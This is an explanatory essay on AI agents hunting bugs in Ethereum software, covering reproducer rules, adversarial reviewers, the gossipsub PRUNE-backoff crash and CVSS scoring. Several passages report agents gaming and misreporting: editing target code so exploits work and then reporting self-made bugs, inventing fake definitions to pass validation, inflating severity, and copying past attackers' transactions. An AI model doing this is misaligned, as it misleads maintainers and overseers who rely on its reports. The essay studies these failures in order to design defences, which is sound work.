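A correct theorem may not apply to the program that runs. Developers write Ethereum contracts in languages such as Solidity and Vyper, and a compiler turns the source into bytecode, the low-level instructions that nodes execute. A proof about the source, or about a simplified mathematical model, applies to the bytecode only if every step from one to the other preserves the proven property.

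Vyper's *Deep Verification* calls this distance the verification gap. The chain runs from the desired property to the deployed bytecode, through the meaning of the source language, the compiler and the rules of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which executes contracts. Machine-checked definitions of Vyper and the EVM exist, and work continues on a compiler proof that would connect them. No widely deployed contract language has the complete chain yet.

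The EVM keeps its working values on a stack of at most 1,024 items, according to the website of the verification language Dafny (2025). Exceeding the limit stops the execution and undoes its effects. The stack does not appear in Solidity source, so a proof that ignores it could show that a function always finishes even though the deployed version can fail. Compilers can also introduce bugs. Researchers who verified the bytecode of Ethereum's deposit contract, which takes in validators' ether, found several critical issues, some of which came from the compiler.

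a16z crypto's *Formal verification of Pectra system contracts with Halmos* splits the job in two: prove that the model has the right properties, then prove that the implementation matches the model. Baxevanis is talking about projects that have done the first part and assumed the second. He says more candidates survive triage in such code than in heavily audited code.

His explanation makes sense, because a proof can remove whole classes of bugs from the code it covers, leaving the rest at the edges, where a reviewer who saw the word "verified" might not look. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine, including the nonce bug, were in unverified code, and four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so he is a party to the dispute. But Cryspen's *The strengths and limits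 of formal verification* describes much the same pattern, with bugs in wrappers and interface code but none in large verified components. Neither source compares acceptance rates, and both concern cryptographic libraries, so they support Baxevanis's explanation more than the claim itself.

A reproducer for a contract bug should run against the deployed bytecode, because an input that breaks only a model of the contract may just reveal a mistake in the model. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* adds that reviewers should look for attacker-controlled values that the model leaves out and for verified components wrongly connected to unverified code.

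### When agents game the success check

Baxevanis lists "gaming the success check" among agents' weaknesses. Cloudflare has seen agents edit the source code to make their exploits work, then report the bugs they created. In the zero-count example, an agent could delete the parser's check, crash the client with an ordinary network message, and appear to have demonstrated a real bug.

Cloudflare's agents also write tests that prove only that a function does what it is meant to do. One agent argued that exec() was a critical vulnerability because it executes things, which is its purpose. Other exploits run successfully but don't prove that a bug is real because their threat model makes no sense. For example, the supposed attacker may already have the power that the attack would give them.

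Sometimes the agent measures the wrong thing. One of Agarwal's tests was supposed to detect a secret leaking from the encryption library wolfSSL, but it instead detected a value that the test itself had computed. He then added a rule that a demonstration must measure the target's behaviour, not its own.

In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), GPT5-Mini was given minimal information about the library and wrote 56 harnesses that passed validation, 10 of which contained fake definitions. The researchers found that missing context encouraged the model to invent definitions to pass validation. Better context should therefore reduce the problem, but a validator still has to check for fake definitions.

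Cloudflare applies four countermeasures, in this order:

1. The hunter states the attacker and the boundary, which the order of the fields in the report format enforces.
2. The hunter supplies a test that runs against the original, untouched code. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working demonstration as fake.
3. Ordinary code checks that the files and paths in the report exist, and that the test and the proposed patch are well formed.
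4. The validator tries to disprove the claim.

The second of these stops an agent from benefiting from its own edits. Cloudflare's *Security Audit*, a published set of instructions for agents, goes further and makes the target read-only while its code runs. But the exec() test would pass on unedited code, and its file paths would all exist. The reproducer rule would not catch it either, because it tests only whether something happens, and an exec() call does execute things. Only the requirement to state the attacker or the final review can catch it, by establishing who can choose what exec() runs. If only the machine's administrator can, the attack crosses no security boundary.

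*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a similar method in CryptoProver, which writes proofs for encryption libraries. Wherever possible, the designers use mechanical checks rather than prompt wording to prevent false successes.

### A reviewer whose only job is to disprove

Cloudflare found that having one agent challenge another's findings worked far better than telling a single agent to be careful. An agent that reviews its own work tends to approve it. The reviewing agent can't file findings of its own, so its only task is to disprove the claim, either by finding a parser check that blocks the bad input or by showing that no attacker could trigger the bug.

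Agarwal's reviewers work in a similar way, with more control over what each one reads. In the first round, two agents argue against the candidate bug and one defends it. The two opposing agents see only the claim, so the defender's reasoning can't sway them. Withholding reasoning helped in the search for bugs in wolfSSL, where three agents had read the same specification and made the same mistake about byte order. An agent that hadn't seen their discussion caught the mistake.

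Agarwal also measured what a different family of models added. Near the end of the process, a model from another company reviewed the surviving candidates and rejected about five, which was 3% of all rejections. In work on the file-system library libfuse, it found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that the first family had approved. These results give some support to Cloudflare's use of a second model for validation, but the numbers are small, and Agarwal did not compare them with a final review by another model from the first family.

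Reviewers that can only disprove a report will sometimes reject a real bug. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected an overflow in lcms2, a library that handles colour profiles, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. An agent asked instead to search for other dimensions that would cause the overflow found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger. The bug became CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal suggests automatically giving every unanimous rejection to a fresh agent told to confirm the bug, but he has not tested the idea.

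### Real bugs that the rule can reject

Some real bugs are hard to reproduce. A bug may appear only when two threads reach the same memory within a microsecond, so a test triggers it once in 1,000 runs. Sheng and colleagues assume that programs behave the same way on every run and exclude intermittent crashes. A bug may also appear only on an operating system the team doesn't have; a Cloudflare agent, for example, asked for a FreeBSD machine. Bugs that depend on the order of several valid steps are even harder for a single agent to demonstrate.

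Strictly applying the reproducer rule would discard all of these candidates along with the nonsense. Baxevanis says such a candidate isn't a finding, but in his post he doesn't say whether his team keeps it, and he doesn't mention any category between accepted and rejected.

Despite its remark about treating undemonstrated findings as fake, Cloudflare counts plausible candidates that need manual reproduction separately from those its validator has rejected. The published audit instructions have a similar verdict, "needs_validation", for a specific suspicion that the source code supports but the agent can't safely test. The agent must name the missing fact and propose a way to establish it, and it may not assign a severity. OpenAI's instructions for triage with its Codex agent also keep confirmed bugs and those that need review in separate queues.

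A middle category could easily become a place to put every weak report. The requirement to name the missing fact is a good defence because it rules out vague claims such as "this looks risky" in favour of ones somebody can test, such as "this needs two threads on a FreeBSD machine". Agarwal had agents rent cloud machines for tests that his own computer couldn't run. Candidates with a strong argument but no successful test could go on to the next review with a flag attached.

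The reproducer rule can also let through bugs that matter very little. A script may crash an unmodified node only because it starts the node with an option that almost nobody uses. Baxevanis therefore also checks whether a real attacker can reach each surviving candidate in a normal configuration, and how the attacker's costs compare with the damage to the network. Cloudflare also asks its models two separate questions, whether the code is buggy and whether an outsider can reach the bug, because they answer each one better alone.

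## Weighing a confirmed bug: the gossipsub crash worked through

After reproducing a crash, Baxevanis's team still has to determine whether an outsider can trigger it in a normal configuration, and how the resources needed for the attack compare with the damage. The team also checks everything the agents report against a running list of issues that are already known, fixed or rejected.

A bug can be serious on one of the first two questions and trivial on the other. Suppose a node stalls for a second whenever a peer sends it ten gigabytes of junk. Any stranger can do that, but the attacker pays more for bandwidth than the network loses. Now suppose a node crashes on one short command that it accepts only from its own operator. That attack would be nearly free, but no outsider could carry it out.

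The gossipsub crash, CVE-2026-34219, is the only bug from the agents' search that outsiders can assess using the same questions. Baxevanis doesn't describe how his team weighed it, so the answers have to come from the public advisory, the CVE record and the client teams' release notes.

### How a very long wait crashes a node

Each gossipsub node keeps a short list of peers to which it forwards complete messages. When it drops a peer from the list, it sends that peer a PRUNE message. The message can include a backoff, the number of seconds the peer should wait before asking to rejoin. The receiving node adds the backoff to the current time and stores the result. A routine task called the heartbeat later checks the stored times to see which waits are over. It adds a small margin to each stored time so that the node doesn't ask to rejoin too soon.

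According to OSV's *GHSA-xqmp-fxgv-xvq5* (2026), the public advisory for the bug, the Rust version of gossipsub accepted backoffs close to the largest possible value. If a clock could only count from 0 to 100, a node that received a backoff of 89 at time 10 would store 99, which fits. At the next heartbeat, it would add a margin of 2 and get 101, which the clock can't represent, so the program would panic.

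The real clock's limit is roughly 292 billion years away, and an honest peer would never come near it. The developers had checked the first addition for impossible results, but not the second. The mistake is easy to make because adding a few seconds to a time that has already passed a check looks harmless.

The crash typically comes 43 to 74 seconds after the message that causes it. A fuzzer that checked for a crash right after each message and then restarted the node would miss it. The advisory includes an example from a node that had been running for about 28 hours, which suggests the reporters tested a running program rather than just calling the faulty function by itself.

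### Why the released version crashes too

The crash also happens in default release builds, though at first it looks limited to debug builds. If gossipsub had stored its times as plain whole numbers, a default release build would have wrapped 99 + 2 on the invented clock around to 0. The wait would have appeared long over, and nothing would have crashed.

But the library stores each time as an Instant, Rust's standard type for a moment in time. Adding a duration to an Instant with `+` calls a function that behaves the same in release builds as in debug builds. It tries a checked addition and panics if the result doesn't fit. The error message is the one in the advisory, "overflow when adding duration to instant".

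The advisory is therefore slightly misleading when it calls the heartbeat's addition "unchecked". The plus sign does check the result, but it can only panic if the result is invalid. Programmers who want to handle the failure have to call the checked addition directly, as the libp2p developers did when storing the time.

A reviewer who remembered only that overflow in Rust is a debug-build problem would have rejected a real bug. Running the reproducer against a release build avoids this mistake, even if the reviewer doesn't know how Instants work. The advisory lists the bug as both an integer overflow and a reachable assertion. The second category describes it better because it means a check that an outsider can cause to fail.

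### Which clients were exposed

The advisory covers only libp2p-gossipsub, the Rust implementation of gossipsub, in every version before 0.49.4. Gossipsub also has implementations in other languages, and most client teams use the one written in their client's language.

Lighthouse was almost certainly exposed. libp2p lists it among the notable users of the Rust library. Sigma Prime, the company that develops Lighthouse, updated libp2p in version 8.1.3 in late March 2026 and told all users to upgrade. The release notes don't mention CVE-2026-34219, because Sigma Prime promised the CVEs for "the coming days", but the number of advisories supports the view that this release fixed it. In *Lighthouse Update #43*, Dapplion says the team patched five advisories in its networking libraries across three mandatory releases in February and March. Sigma Prime listed four for the first two releases, which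 leaves one for version 8.1.3, consistent with the gossipsub crash.

There is weaker evidence that the bug affected Grandine, a smaller client also written in Rust. Its developers updated a networking library called eth2_libp2p in version 2.0.2. On March 31, the day after the advisory, they released version 2.0.4 with updated dependencies and unspecified security fixes. Grandine probably contained the bug, though its developers don't mention it by name.

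The other main consensus clients use different code. Prysm uses the Go version of libp2p, according to ethereum.org's page *go-libp2p*, and Teku uses the Java version, according to *Teku networking*. Nimbus uses nim-libp2p, according to that library's developers. Lodestar, which the Linux Foundation lists as a TypeScript client, runs a JavaScript version of gossipsub.

| Consensus client | Language | Gossipsub implementation | Exposed to CVE-2026-34219? |
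|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | Rust | Rust | Almost certainly, before 8.1.3 |
| Grandine | Rust | Probably Rust | Probably, before 2.0.4 |
| Prysm | Go | Go | No |
| Teku | Java | Java | No |
| Nimbus | Nim | Nim | No |
| Lodestar | TypeScript | JavaScript | No |

Four of the six consensus clients do not use the library that crashed, so the press reports that all of them depended on it were wrong. Different implementations can contain similar mistakes, as Geth and Parity once did, but nothing in the advisory suggests that happened here.

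The bug could also affect projects outside Ethereum. The libp2p developers' list of users includes Forest, which is software for the Filecoin storage network, and Substrate, the framework behind Polkadot. A project on the list was exposed only if it used the gossipsub part of the library and accepted connections from outside.

### What the attack costs and what it could damage

Baxevanis's first question has a clear answer. Consensus clients use gossipsub to exchange blocks and votes, so an operator can't switch it off and still take part in the network. An attacker only has to become a peer, which any computer can do. MITRE's *libp2p-gossipsub* (2026), the official CVE record, lists the attack as requiring no privileges and no action by the victim.

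The attack works only with certain time values. On the invented clock, a stored time of 98 causes no crash, because 98 + 2 is 100, which still fits. The check on the first addition rejects anything above 100, so only 99 and 100 cause a crash. Real nodes also crash only on values in a narrow range near the maximum, and that range depends on how long the machine has been running.

This may be why CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that attackers could not automate the attack. CISA gave no reasons for its assessment, which it added to the CVE record on March 31 along with a note that it knew of no exploitation.

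The damage to one operator is small. According to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI Agents Found a Real Validator Bug*, a validator goes offline until the operator restarts it, and the operator loses some rewards in the meantime. Restarting is only a temporary fix, because the attacker can reconnect and send the message again.

Damage to the network depends on how many nodes an attacker could keep down at once. If Lighthouse still had its August 2025 share of 42.7%, losing every Lighthouse node would have left 57.3% of the deposits voting, less than the two-thirds needed to finalize blocks. Taking down the nodes behind about 78% of Lighthouse's share (33.3 ÷ 42.7) would have been enough to stop finalization.

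For a sense of scale, a bug in Prysm cut participation to 75% in December 2025, Coinlive reported, which was still above two-thirds. Validators missed 18.5% of the slots, the 12-second turns in which they propose blocks, and lost about 382 ether in voting rewards. Developers said the outage could have been far worse if the bug had been in Lighthouse.

Keeping most Lighthouse nodes down would be much harder than crashing one. The attacker would have to find each node, get one of its limited peer connections, send a value that works on that machine and repeat the attack after every restart. But none of this requires a deposit, a stolen password or much computing power. Baxevanis separates bugs that any single peer can trigger from those that need special access or huge resources, and this bug is in the first group.

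Another bug that AI helped find in an Ethereum client would have been even easier to exploit on a large scale, because the attacker would not have had to contact each node separately. The security company Octane reported that a single malformed transaction could make validators running Nethermind miss their turns to propose blocks. DL News quotes the company as saying this could have continued across all of them for as long as the transaction stayed in the pool of pending transactions. The Ethereum Foundation confirmed that the bug was severe and paid $50,000 for it, according to ForkLog.

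Neither case has an exact ratio of resources needed to damage done, and Baxevanis doesn't say that his team calculates one. A rough comparison is enough for triage, where the only question is whether a client team should interrupt its other work. A client team should do so for the gossipsub crash, because the attack takes few resources and the most exposed client made up more than a third of the network.

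### A different bug in the same field

The libp2p project had published another advisory on March 18, twelve days before the gossipsub one. OSV's *GHSA-gc42-3jg7-rxr2* (2026) describes CVE-2026-33040, a remote crash that an attacker could cause by sending a PRUNE message with an enormous backoff. Both bugs affect the same package and involve the same field of the same message. An outsider called revofusion had reported the earlier one through the Foundation's bug bounty.

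The two bugs fail at different additions. The first needed a backoff so large that the node could not store the sum of the backoff and the current time. On the invented clock, a node at time 10 that receives a backoff of 95 would have to store 105, so it panics immediately. The developers fixed this in version 0.49.3 by making the first addition checked. They left the heartbeat's addition unchanged, so a slightly smaller backoff still crashed the node about a minute later.

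| Version of the library | Backoff of 95 at time 10 | Backoff of 89 at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.49.3 | Panics when storing 105 | Stores 99, panics at the next heartbeat |
| 0.49.3 | Catches the impossible time | Stores 99, panics at the next heartbeat |
| 0.49.4 | Catches the impossible time | No panic |

Anyone comparing the two reports by their wording would probably call the second a duplicate. Both describe a remote crash from an overflow caused by the PRUNE backoff in Rust gossipsub. A dedup key such as gossipsub/prune-backoff/overflow would put them under the same entry, marked "fixed", and the team would have rejected a working attack on the version that was supposed to be safe.

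When a candidate resembles a bug that developers have already fixed, a team can run its reproducer against the fixed version to find out whether it is a new bug. Here, the first bug's reproducer would do nothing to version 0.49.3, but the second's would still crash it, so the second bug is new. The team can automate this check, which doesn't require judging how similar two descriptions are.

It doesn't work when neither bug has a fix yet. Cloudflare's agents then judge whether one fix would close both reports, but the gossipsub bugs show that the answer can depend on which fix is chosen. A check on the first addition closes only one path, while a limit on the wait any peer may request, say one day, would have closed both. So it is safer to tell the maintainers about both paths even if one patch could cover them, because they may choose one that closes only one path.

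The first bug may have led the Foundation's agents to the second. The Foundation's team runs the bounty, so it had revofusion's report before the public did. Its gap-filling agents could then have tested the obvious hypothesis that other code used the same backoff unsafely. The dates also fit. Sigma Prime released *sigp/lighthouse v8.1.2*, which contained the first fix, around March 9, and the CVE number for the second bug dates from March 26.

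But this is only an inference. The advisory credits the Foundation's security team without mentioning agents, and the CVE record lists the method of discovery as "UNKNOWN". Baxevanis writes that agents found the bug but doesn't say what they were looking for at the time. They could equally have come across it in an unrelated search of libp2p.

### Keeping a list of known issues

Baxevanis says that without a list of what is already known, fixed or rejected, agents keep finding and reporting the same closed issues. A new session has no memory of earlier ones, so an agent that reads the same suspicious line will flag it again. The dedup key handles duplicate reports from agents working at the same time, and the list stops an agent from repeating work that another finished weeks ago.

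Checking the list also takes the least work of the team's three checks, since it needs no working attack or estimate of damage, so it makes sense to do it first. But a real bug could match an old entry and nobody would look at it again, so it matters how much each entry records.

For a fixed bug, the entry should include the reproducer and the version that contains the fix, which made it possible to distinguish the two gossipsub bugs. For a rejected candidate, it should include the reason and the commit at which the reason held. The invented division by zero, for example, is a false positive only while the parser rejects a count of zero. If a developer later moves the check or adds another path to the function, the old entry will suppress a report of what is now a real bug. Baxevanis doesn't say whether his team reopens rejections when the code changes.

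Some rejections are also wrong from the start. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected the lcms2 overflow that later became a CVE, and a list that recorded their verdict as final would have hidden it.

A complete list has to include bugs that are still secret. The Foundation's team receives the bounty reports, so it can recognise a duplicate of an unpublished bug, while outsiders have to guess. The company Octane and a researcher called Guhu submitted 17 issues to a contest, and client teams fixed 16 of them. Octane considered nine severe but could say only that six of those were "believed to be unique".

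Duplicates are likely when many people search the same code. The five advisories that Lighthouse's developers patched in early 2026 all concerned three networking libraries, and the fixes came within four weeks. Dapplion says the number of reports written with language models rose sharply during the year, and sorting them now takes a meaningful share of the team's development time. He considers the time well spent because enough of the reports are real, but a duplicate takes just as long to sort and adds nothing.

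Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of its own bug-hunting results counts a duplicate report as a true positive if the bug is real. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can recognise a bug, but it is less useful to a maintainer who receives the same report twice.

### One crash with three severities

Whoever publishes a vulnerability usually scores it from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. Two versions of the system are in use, and the gossipsub crash scores 5.9 (medium) under version 3.1 and 8.2 (high) under version 4.0. But the text of the advisory describes the impact as "critical".

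The gap between the scores comes largely from one judgement. Version 3.1 multiplies numbers that stand for how easy the attack is, adds a number for the harm and rounds up. For a bug that only crashes a program, the harm is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The ease of this attack is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22

where the three values of 0.85 mean that the attack works over a network, needs no privileges and needs no action by the victim. The 0.44 means that its complexity is high. The sum is 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9. If the scorer had judged the complexity low, 0.77 would have replaced 0.44, the ease would have been 3.89 and the score 7.5. One answer decides whether the crash is medium or high.

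Version 4.0 splits that answer in two. The scorer rated the complexity of the gossipsub attack as low but recorded that the attack has a requirement, presumably the narrow range of values that work. The first backoff bug, which has no such requirement but otherwise got the same answers, scores 8.7. The same circumstance therefore lowers the score by half a point under version 4.0, compared with 1.6 points under version 3.1, and the crash stays in the high band.

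The bug does not rate as "critical" under either system. In version 3.1, a crash can score at most 7.5 if the harm stays within the affected program. Nobody has said who wrote the word, so it can't be treated as an example of an agent exaggerating. A person at the Foundation or in the libp2p project may have used it to mean that the bug was urgent.

They would have had a point, because these scores leave out much of what Baxevanis asks about. CVSS rates the harm to one installation and, separately, to other systems that depend on it. The scorer entered "none" for the other systems. The calculation doesn't include the share of Ethereum's validators that run Lighthouse, so the same crash in a client with 1% of the network would also score 8.2. The people responsible for the software used their own judgement, and Sigma Prime made the update mandatory.

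OSV gives both severity scores, the CVE record gives only the 8.2 (high), and GitLab's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026) gives only the 5.9 (medium). A company that patches high-severity bugs at once and leaves medium ones for later would treat the same crash differently depending on which database it uses.

### How well agents rate their own bugs

If people and standard formulas disagree this much, some disagreement with agents is inevitable. Baxevanis makes a more specific complaint, that agents inflate severity to match how dramatic the write-up sounds.

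Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a comparison that supports him. Echo, a software supply-chain security vendor, looked at 27 bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found and that had received CVE numbers by late May. It compared the severity the model gave each bug with the eventual rating from independent CVSS scoring and the software's maintainers.

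| Severity | Claude Mythos Preview | Eventual rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 bugs, and the model had overstated the severity of 13 of those. Only one of the eight bugs it rated critical kept that rating.

Two of the corrections were large. The model rated a bug in Temporal, a system for running business workflows, as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 (low) because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about. The model also rated a bug in the storage system MinIO as critical, but an outside firm rated it high and MinIO settled on medium. That attack requires a key with full control of the cluster and only lets the attacker read data. In both cases the model had found a real flaw but misjudged who could exploit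 it, which Baxevanis's reachability check is meant to determine. The totals in the table imply that the other eleven overstated ratings were only one level too high.

Twenty-seven bugs is a small sample, and those with CVE numbers by May might not be typical. The eventual ratings also come from different people using different rules, so some of the mismatches could be due to the raters as much as the model.

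Anthropic's dashboard has a much larger dataset, covering 1,868 findings as of November 2, 2026. It compares Claude's severity rating for each finding with that of the outside security firm that reviewed it. The two ratings matched exactly in 88.0% of cases. Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower, so it still overstated severity about three times as often as it understated it.

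The firms upheld 1,079 of Claude's 1,128 high ratings (96%), but only 170 of its 302 critical ones (56%). Claude rated most of the findings high, which raises the overall figure.

Anthropic says the firms tend to give lower ratings because they consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it makes its own. Maintainers know still more about how people use their software, as the MinIO case shows, and their ratings count in Echo's comparison but not in this one. That could explain part of the gap between 12% disagreement and 52%. It's also possible that reviewers who see a model's rating before giving their own are inclined to keep it. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't state whether the firms saw Claude's ratings first.

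Help Net Security concludes that a team that sorted its queue by the model's ratings would put the wrong work at the top. Anthropic's larger comparison partly contradicts this. Of the 189 findings the firms rated critical, Claude had also rated 170 critical, or 90%. A reviewer who started with Claude's critical group would reach nearly all of the worst bugs early, but would also have to read 132 findings that didn't belong there. The ratings are less useful for less severe findings. Of the 55 findings the firms rated low, Claude had rated 26 high or critical.

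An agent's severity rating is therefore reasonably useful for deciding what to read first, but it is a poor basis for what to tell a client team. The team needs the facts behind the rating, such as who can send the message, which clients run the code and what share of the network those clients have. A person can check each of these facts separately.

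## Finding bugs that depend on a sequence of steps

An attacker can cause the gossipsub crash with a single message. Other bugs appear only when several operations run in a particular order, though each operation is valid and works properly when tested alone. Baxevanis considers difficulty with these bugs the most important of the agent weaknesses he lists. He finds that a single agent session reasons well about one step but badly about a sequence, and he warns that a team using agents in place of sequence tests will miss the most expensive bugs.

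### Three valid steps in a harmful order

Suppose a lending contract lets members deposit, withdraw and borrow money, and transfer it to each other. Each member has a credit limit, which should always equal their balance. The contract stores this limit and recalculates it after every deposit and withdrawal, but the programmer forgot to make it do the same after transfers. The contract also rejects any withdrawal or transfer that would leave a member owing more than their balance.

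Alice deposits 100, transfers it to a second account that she controls, and borrows 100.

| Step | Alice's balance | Alice's credit limit | Alice's debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Transfer 100 | 0 | 100 (should be 0) | 0 |
| Borrow 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

She can now withdraw the original 100 from her second account and leave with 200, at the other members' expense.

The order of the steps matters. If Alice borrows before the transfer, the contract rejects the transfer because she would owe 100 with nothing left in her account. An extra deposit of 1 between the transfer and the loan also hides the bug, because it resets her limit to 1.

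Someone who reads one function at a time could easily miss this bug. The transfer code moves the right amount, and the borrowing code correctly compares the loan with the limit. To see the bug, a reader has to notice that one function is missing a line and know that another function relies on that line.

Trying every sequence quickly becomes impractical. A contract with ten operations has 10^6, or a million, possible sequences of six. A computer that runs 1,000 sequences a second could try them all in about 17 minutes. But each operation also needs an amount. With ten possible amounts, there are 100 choices at each step and 100^6, or a trillion, possible sequences, which would take the same computer about 32 years.

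### How a stateful test works

A stateful test runs a sequence of operations against the real code without resetting it between operations. The tester lists the operations and says how to choose their amounts, and the software generates the sequences.

The tester also writes a model, a much simpler program that tracks what the state should be. For the lending contract, the model could be a table of balances and debts. It doesn't need to store credit limits, because it can calculate them from the balances. After each step, the software compares the contract with the model and checks the invariants.

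The choice of invariant affects how soon the test fails. The invariant "nobody owes more than their balance" fails only when Alice borrows. "Every credit limit equals its owner's balance" fails one step earlier, at the transfer, so the test can find the bug without trying a loan.

The first failing sequence might have forty steps and involve five members, which makes the cause hard to see. The software therefore shrinks it by removing steps, rerunning the test, and keeping each removal only if the test still fails. It then reduces the amounts in the same way. For the invariant about debts, it would end up with three steps: deposit 1, transfer 1, borrow 1. This short sequence can also serve as the reproducer.

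The test depends on the model being right. If the model also stored the limit without recalculating it, as the contract does, the two would agree and the comparison would pass despite the bug.

### Leaving the running to the test

Baxevanis recommends having agents suggest sequences worth trying and a stateful test run them. An agent reading the lending contract could find that deposits and withdrawals recalculate the limit while transfers don't. It might then suggest starting with a deposit and ending with a transfer and a loan. That fixes three of the six steps, which cuts the million sequences to 1,000, not counting the choice of amounts.

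Under this arrangement, an agent's mistake wastes a moment of computer time instead of the developer time that a bad bug report would waste. Reserving some computer time for random sequences would still be sensible, because otherwise the test would try only the orders that agents thought of.

Baxevanis says agents work well in this role. He doesn't describe a bug that his team found this way or compare the results with random testing, so his advice is based on the team's experience.

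The gossipsub crash is a partial exception to the weakness he describes. Agents found it even though it takes two steps, the message and a later heartbeat. But the heartbeat runs automatically, so nobody had to work out the right order.

### Fort's "jagged frontier" tests

Baxevanis adds that an agent's success on one task does not reliably predict its success on the next. He cites Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it presented several old bugs that the model had found. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the code containing two of these bugs to small, cheap models and tested more than 25 models on a short Java exercise.

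The first bug was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing code. The code copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space with about 96 bytes left, so up to 304 bytes can overwrite other memory. All eight models that Fort tested found it, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters.

The second bug had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years. It is harder to see because the numbers wrap around, which lets a carefully chosen value pass two comparisons that should contradict each other. The code then deletes every entry in a list and tries to write to an entry that no longer exists. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F.

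The Java exercise is the closest of the three to a sequence problem. The code puts "safe", the user's input and "moresafe" into a list, removes the first item and then reads the second. The second item is now "moresafe", so the user's input never reaches the database. Each step is simple, but a model has to track how the list changes to get the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and many other models from the large laboratories got it wrong.

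| Model | Java exercise | FreeBSD bug | Recognised the fixed FreeBSD code | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Wrong | Found | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | Right | Found | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Qwen3 32B | Right in 3 of 4 runs | Found | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | Wrong | Found | 1 of 3 | D |

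GPT-OSS-120b gave the best answer on OpenBSD but failed the Java exercise. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD bug 9.8 out of 10 for severity but labeled the vulnerable OpenBSD code robust. Fort calls this uneven performance a jagged frontier.

After Fort published his results, Chase Brower pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then tested both versions and added the results to his post, which is why the table has a column on fixed code. The six models in the table recognised the repaired code as safe in only 6 of 18 runs. This makes the perfect detection score much less meaningful, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would also get one.

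Fort himself lists other limitations. He gave each model the right function, often with hints, but no tools to run code. He first ran the Java exercise in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it. In his summary of that exercise, he writes that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but his table gives Opus 4 a partial pass and Opus 4.1 and 4.5 borderline passes.

Fort's *System Over Model* answers the objection about choosing the function in advance. He built a simple scanner, ran it on the whole FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, and reports that cheap models found real bugs without being told which function to examine. His company has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the surrounding system matters more than the model. The results support Baxevanis's advice to check every candidate separately, but they provide little evidence about bugs that span several operations,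 because Fort's main tests covered one function at a time.

One part of the FreeBSD work did involve a sequence of steps. A full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow provided only 304, so Mythos Preview split its attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this when Fort described the problem to them, although several suggested other workarounds, which he did not test.

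### What Mythos Preview could chain together

Cloudflare similarly found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs in Cloudflare's own code into one serious, working exploit. Other leading models, run in the same pipeline, found many of the same bugs, and some reasoned about them better than Cloudflare expected. But they typically described an interesting bug and stopped, leaving it unclear whether anyone could exploit it. Cloudflare does not say how many exploits Mythos Preview completed this way.

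This seems to contradict Baxevanis, but chaining flaws is a somewhat different skill from finding a harmful order of steps. A hunter can spot and report each flaw in a chain separately. In Alice's case, the deposit, the transfer and the loan would each pass an ordinary test, so there may be no smaller bug reports to combine. Both tasks require tracking what each step changes, so a model that improves at one will probably improve at the other.

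Mythos Preview also benefited from running code. It wrote an attack, ran it, read the error and tried again. An agent working this way does some of what Baxevanis wants from a stateful test, since running the program shows it what state each step produces. His criticism applies best to a session that tries to work out the whole sequence by reading code without running it.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

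Attacks on contracts provide some evidence of how well agents handle sequences of steps, since they often take several transactions or calls even when the underlying flaw is simple. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after every model in the study was released. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

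The agents had to read the state of a copied blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and carry out the attack without hints. EVMBench, an earlier test from OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec, reported a 72.2% success rate on a selected set of exploits. Peng and colleagues note that EVMBench's exploit tasks were easier and that models may have seen many of its bugs in training. Zhou works at BlockSec, a contract security firm, and the firm has an interest in showing that audits still need people. The experiments ended on March 8, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

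a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes a test on 20 past price-manipulation attacks, in which an attacker borrows a large sum, distorts a price, profits from a contract that trusts that price and repays the loan. GPT 5.4 at first produced a profitable attack in 10 cases. The researchers then discovered that it had used a blockchain search service to look up the original attackers' transactions and copy from them. The 50% success rate therefore says little about whether the model could have worked out the steps itself.

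More recent evidence favours the models. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #190* reported that a group used ChatGPT to build a full-chain exploit of the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty. Such an exploit combines everything an attacker needs to get from a web page to control outside the browser's protections. Skilled people may have done much of the planning, but AI is clearly useful for this kind of work.

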